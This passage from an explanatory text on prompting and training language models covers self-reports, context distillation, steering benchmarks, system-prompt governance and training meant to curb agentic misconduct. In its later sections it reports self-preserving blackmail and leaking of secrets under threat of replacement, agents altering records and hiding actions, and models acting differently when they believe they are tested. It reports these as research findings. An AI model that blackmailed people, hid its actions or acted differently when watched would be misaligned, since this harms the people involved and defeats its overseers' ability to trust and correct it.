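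The other reading is that a model writes what a reflective person would plausibly write, since its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. This explains why the base model claims to detect an injection equally often whether or not there was one, why successful reports include embellishments, and why some arguments leave out the professor's opinion. It would also explain why phrases such as "let me check" are so common in reasoning models whose checks rarely change anything. Chen and colleagues sorted such steps into categories like self-monitoring, but they use the human terms only to describe the text and make no claim about the mechanism behind it.

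The readings are compatible if they apply to different parts of a report. In Lindsey's successful trials, the detection and the concept's name came from the model's internal state, while the description of how the thought felt may have been invented. Both parts appear in the same fluent paragraph, and a reader can't tell from the wording which part came from the internal state.

Confidence ratings are an intermediate case. Models predict their own success better than chance, so their ratings contain some information, but ordinary text prediction might explain this. For example, a model may have learned that questions about obscure films often get wrong answers, which requires no access to its own state. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own processing as such. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*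 (2026) similarly argues that accurate self-reports often can't establish whether a model is introspecting without evidence about the mechanism that produces them.

For someone who only wants to know which answers to recheck, how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones matters more than where that confidence comes from. The source becomes more important when someone wants to know why a model took some action, because a plausible guess about what models usually do could hide the actual cause.

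### Better answers and true reports

A reflective prompt can improve an answer even if the reflection misdescribes the model's processing. For instance, listing counterexamples can help a model whether or not the list describes anything the model was already doing. Chen and colleagues had models look for the cause of a failed answer. The repaired answers showed that the search was useful, but not that the models had found the real cause of their first mistakes.

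A model can also report accurately on its own thinking without giving better answers. Opus 4.1's correct reports of injected concepts did not improve its answer to any problem, and rating confidence after answering, even perfectly, does not change the answers. A prompt writer who wants both accurate reports and better answers has to test for each separately.

To test whether a line in the prompt affects accuracy, a user has to compare answers with and without it. To test the model's confidence ratings, the user can collect a few dozen rated answers, check them, and see whether the wrong ones have lower ratings. The user can also ask the same question in several new conversations and see how much the answers vary. This gives a second estimate of doubt that doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, although a model can repeat the same error every time.

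A user can test a model's explanation by changing the factor it cited. Suppose the model recommends one of two laptops and attributes the choice to battery life. The user can start a new conversation, give both laptops the same battery life, and ask again several times. If the model still nearly always recommends the same laptop, the difference in battery life was not necessary for the choice, and something the explanation left out was enough to produce it.

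## Prompting compared with training as a way to set behaviour

A user can change a model's behaviour only through its input text, while the developer can also change the model's weights through further training. A developer can combine the two methods by using a prompt to produce a behaviour and then training the model to show it without the prompt.

### Training a prompt into the weights

In 2021 Anthropic had only base models and wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt improved the models' scores on a test of harmlessness, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. It made small models write worse programs, apparently because the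 text confused them, but helped models with 13 and 52 billion parameters write better ones.

The prompt probably took up about three quarters of the models' 8,192-token context window. Training the model on the 14 conversations would save that space, but it has a different effect from prompting. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list learns that such lists are common but doesn't start its next text with 64.

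Askell and colleagues therefore used a method they called context distillation.

1. Take a passage of ordinary text, for example from the model's original training data.
2. Put the prompt in front of the passage, run the original model, and record its probabilities for the next token at each position in the passage.
3. Run a second copy of the model on the passage without the prompt.
4. Measure how far the copy's probabilities are from the recorded ones, and adjust the copy's weights to reduce the gap.
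5. Repeat with many other passages.

With *C* for the prompt, *X* for the passage, *p*₀ for the original model and *p*θ for the copy, training minimises

*L*(θ) = *D*ₖₗ( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*θ(*X*) )

*D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. At a single position, it is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens, where *p* is the prompted model's probability and *q* the copy's. Suppose the prompted model gives "Sure" 70 percent, "No" 20 percent and a third token 10 percent, while the copy gives them 30, 20 and 50 percent. The gap is

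0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.43

If training changes the copy's probabilities to 65, 20 and 15 percent, the gap falls to 0.01. When the gap is zero, the copy predicts exactly what the original model would predict with the prompt.

The distilled models kept most of the prompt's benefits. They did about as well as prompted models on many of the tests, and their output became less toxic by a similar amount. Both methods slightly lowered scores on a test of predicting a passage's last word. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time, which the researchers consider weak evidence of a small loss. Distillation's advantage over plain training on the conversations was much smaller when the model also received a short prompt.

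A distilled model has no prompt to lose attention as the text grows, but the prompt's effect may still fade somewhat. The model is trained to match a prompted model's behaviour, which may already show little of the prompt late in a long passage. The distilled model can also inherit other faults. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompt might only make a model imitate an honest assistant, for example by implying that it can book a flight when it can't, and a model trained to match it would learn to do the same.

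### Speed, cost, reach and persistence

| | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An edit can take effect within hours | Developers need data, a training run and new tests |
| Cost | The model processes the text in every conversation | Most of the expense comes before release |
| Reach | Only products that use the prompt | Every product that uses the model |
| Persistence | Can fade in a long conversation, and ends when someone deletes the line | Lasts until further training changes it |
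| Who can do it | Anyone who can write to the model | Whoever controls the weights or has access to a training service |

A prompt adds tokens to every conversation, so the total grows with use. The extracted Claude Fable 5 prompt, at about 30,000 tokens, adds about 30 billion tokens over a million conversations, although software can reuse much of the computation if the prompt doesn't change. A training set can be far smaller, such as the 3 million tokens Anthropic used to improve Claude's ethical conduct. But training also requires the developer to produce the examples and check that the model hasn't become worse in other ways.

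Training applies a rule wherever the model is used, which is useful for safety rules but a drawback for rules that suit only one product. For example, a tutor should not write a pupil's essay, but a general assistant may help an adult draft one. Prompts are better suited to such product-specific rules, and to facts that change after training, such as the closure of a helpline. Training suits stable habits that the developer wants everywhere, and Anthropic seems to have moved some of Claude's style rules from the prompt into training for this reason.

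### Prompts, fine-tuning and changes to activations

Whether prompting or training is more reliable depends partly on the task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. It used 500 concepts at a time and two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers tested prompting with instructions that a language model wrote for each concept. They tested fine-tuning by training the model further on 72 replies that contained the concept. They also tried steering, in which software adds a pattern to the model's activations as it writes. The simplest pattern was the difference between average activations with and without the concept, much like the patterns Lindsey used to plant concepts in Claude. Researchers can also find patterns with a sparse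 autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each of which they can label and strengthen.

A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it answered the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any rating is zero. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the request therefore scores zero. The table averages results across the two layers of each model where the researchers tried steering.

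| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering with a trained pattern (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied with the best fine-tuning on the smaller model and clearly beat it on the larger one, probably because a larger model understands instructions better. Steering involved a trade-off, since stronger steering made the model worse at answering the request.

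More recently, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the weakest method by using labelled data to choose and label the autoencoder's features. This brought the method's score close to that of LoRA, which is still well below prompting if LoRA's original score is the standard.

*AxBench* favours prompting in several ways. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, 72 examples are few for fine-tuning, replies of at most 128 tokens were too short for the prompt's effect to fade, and nobody tried to persuade the model to ignore its instruction. The test is good evidence that a prompt is the best first choice for changing what a model writes about, but it can't show which method would better enforce a rule that a model has some reason to break.

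### Prohibitions when the stakes are high

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models did have such a reason. The model managed email at a fictional company, and its system prompt gave it the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was abandoning this goal and would replace the model that day, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Explicit prohibitions in the system prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail from 96 to 37 percent, and its rate of leaking secrets to a competitor in a similar scenario from 96 to 75 percent.

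A reduction of that size would be welcome for a style rule, but it is not enough for an act that a model should never commit. To make the test hard, the researchers closed off every harmless way to reach the goal, so these rates don't predict how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. They do show that other text in the context, including another line of the same system prompt, can override a clear prohibition.

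The goal a prompt sets may matter as much as its prohibitions. In a version with no threat of replacement and no added prohibitions, Opus 4 leaked documents in 57 percent of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in 2 percent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A developer who checks a prompt for missing prohibitions should also ask what the assigned goal would justify. To prevent the worst outcomes, it is safer not to rely on the wording at all, for instance by having a person approve each email before the agent can send it.

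### Which training carries over

Anthropic has since tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When Claude had to act on its own with tools, it seems to have relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

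The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical instructions in the prompt while Claude wrote the examples | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
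| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the second row already showed the right action, so examples of good conduct alone achieved little. For the third row, the researchers added text to the system prompt, such as an instruction to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Claude then wrote replies that discussed its values, and the researchers removed the added text before training on the replies. As in context distillation, a prompt produced the behaviour and training made it last, but here the model learned from finished replies instead of probabilities.

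The advice examples in the last row generalised furthest. In them, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only comments, but training on them also changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

Training on cases close to the test lowered misconduct on the test but not on separate, broader audits, so it could hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in the broader audit.

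Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which described the test scenarios. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit remained after later training with rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents of this kind can determine what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave.

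OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less success. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through maths and coding problems. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but did not differ significantly on average in tests of agents. In most chat tests, the copy trained on bad examples did about as well as the one trained on good examples. It did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, though worse on blackmail.

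The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character and the reasons behind it, while OpenAI's were about fictional AIs. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. If documents work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later safety examples, as Li and Wichers's result suggests, leaving it out would have hidden much of their benefit. Nobody has tested these explanations side by side.

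Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, which never chose blackmail in the company's tests. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up to the blackmail tests describes further failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a human to act for them.

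Training makes a behaviour last but doesn't guarantee that it will appear in new kinds of situations. Prompting has the same weakness, since the prompt's author can't foresee every case either. With both methods, developers learn most from tests that differ from the cases they had in mind.

### Whether prompt text is evidence of behaviour

Outsiders can read a model's prompt but not its weights, and governments have begun to treat system prompts as something to inspect. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues found eight policy documents that deal with them. Under US Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can disclose their system prompts or other documents, such as evaluations, as evidence of neutrality. A White House memorandum from December 2025 lets agencies ask for the prompts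 that companies along the supply chain have added, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to test their effects.

Under the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should write a specification that contains the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics it refuses and the system prompt, and give it to the people who evaluate the model. A British ethics framework for the public sector advises projects to document their system prompts, and a draft guide from Singapore proposes tests of how a prompt affects data leaks and needless refusals.

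These policies assume that a reader can predict something about a model's behaviour from its prompt. To see whether research supports this, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that the papers' claims about system prompts and other standing instructions conflict on nearly every point.

| Subject | Claim in some papers | Claim in others |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Stating values makes unsafe output rarer | Models follow built-in values more reliably than a user's |
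| Stability | Ranked instructions keep behaviour consistent | Models break explicit rules, especially over many turns |
| Roles | A role adapts a model to its task | The effect of a role may be largely random |
| Fine-tuning | Prompting is faster and cheaper, with strong results | Fine-tuning gives better results |
| Length | Longer, more specific prompts work better | Shorter prompts work better |

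Many of these claims could be true of different models and tasks. The review also records claims without combining the underlying measurements, so it can't establish which are right. Many of the models it covers are now old. But someone inspecting a prompt faces the same difficulty, because the effect of a line depends on the model.

Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle but the model's behaviour does not. For example, if training has left a model with a political lean, the line "Treat political questions neutrally" in a vendor's prompt may remove the lean, reduce it or do nothing, and the inspector can find out which only by comparing replies. A model can also have a lean that nothing in its prompt reveals, as did the agent with no assigned side in the farm programme trial.

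The best argument for disclosure is that it exposes bad instructions, which users can rarely detect from the replies. The analysts in that trial missed the agent's hidden instructions, but anyone who read its system prompt would have seen them at once. Lin and colleagues could find the harmful instructions in their audit only because the prompts had leaked or their owners had disclosed them. A harmful instruction is good evidence of what a company wanted, even if the model doesn't always obey it. It is much stronger evidence than a reassuring instruction, which a company can easily write whatever its intentions.

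Companies' reasons for keeping system prompts secret include protecting their work from competitors and their safety rules from attackers. Secrecy gives limited protection, because researchers have extracted system prompts from many models with high success rates. Partial disclosure is a bigger problem, because the harmful lines may be in the unpublished part, as xAI said they were with Grok in July 2025.

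Prompts also change often, so a disclosed text can soon be out of date. The European code doesn't require a record of changes or new tests after an edit. Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies keep such a record and pair the text with tests of behaviour that cover all layers of instructions together. Anthropic's comparison of self-harm conversations with and without the claude.ai prompt is the kind of evidence a regulator could ask for.

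Tests of behaviour can also mislead. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It committed blackmail in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded that it was in a test, and in 55.1 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real.
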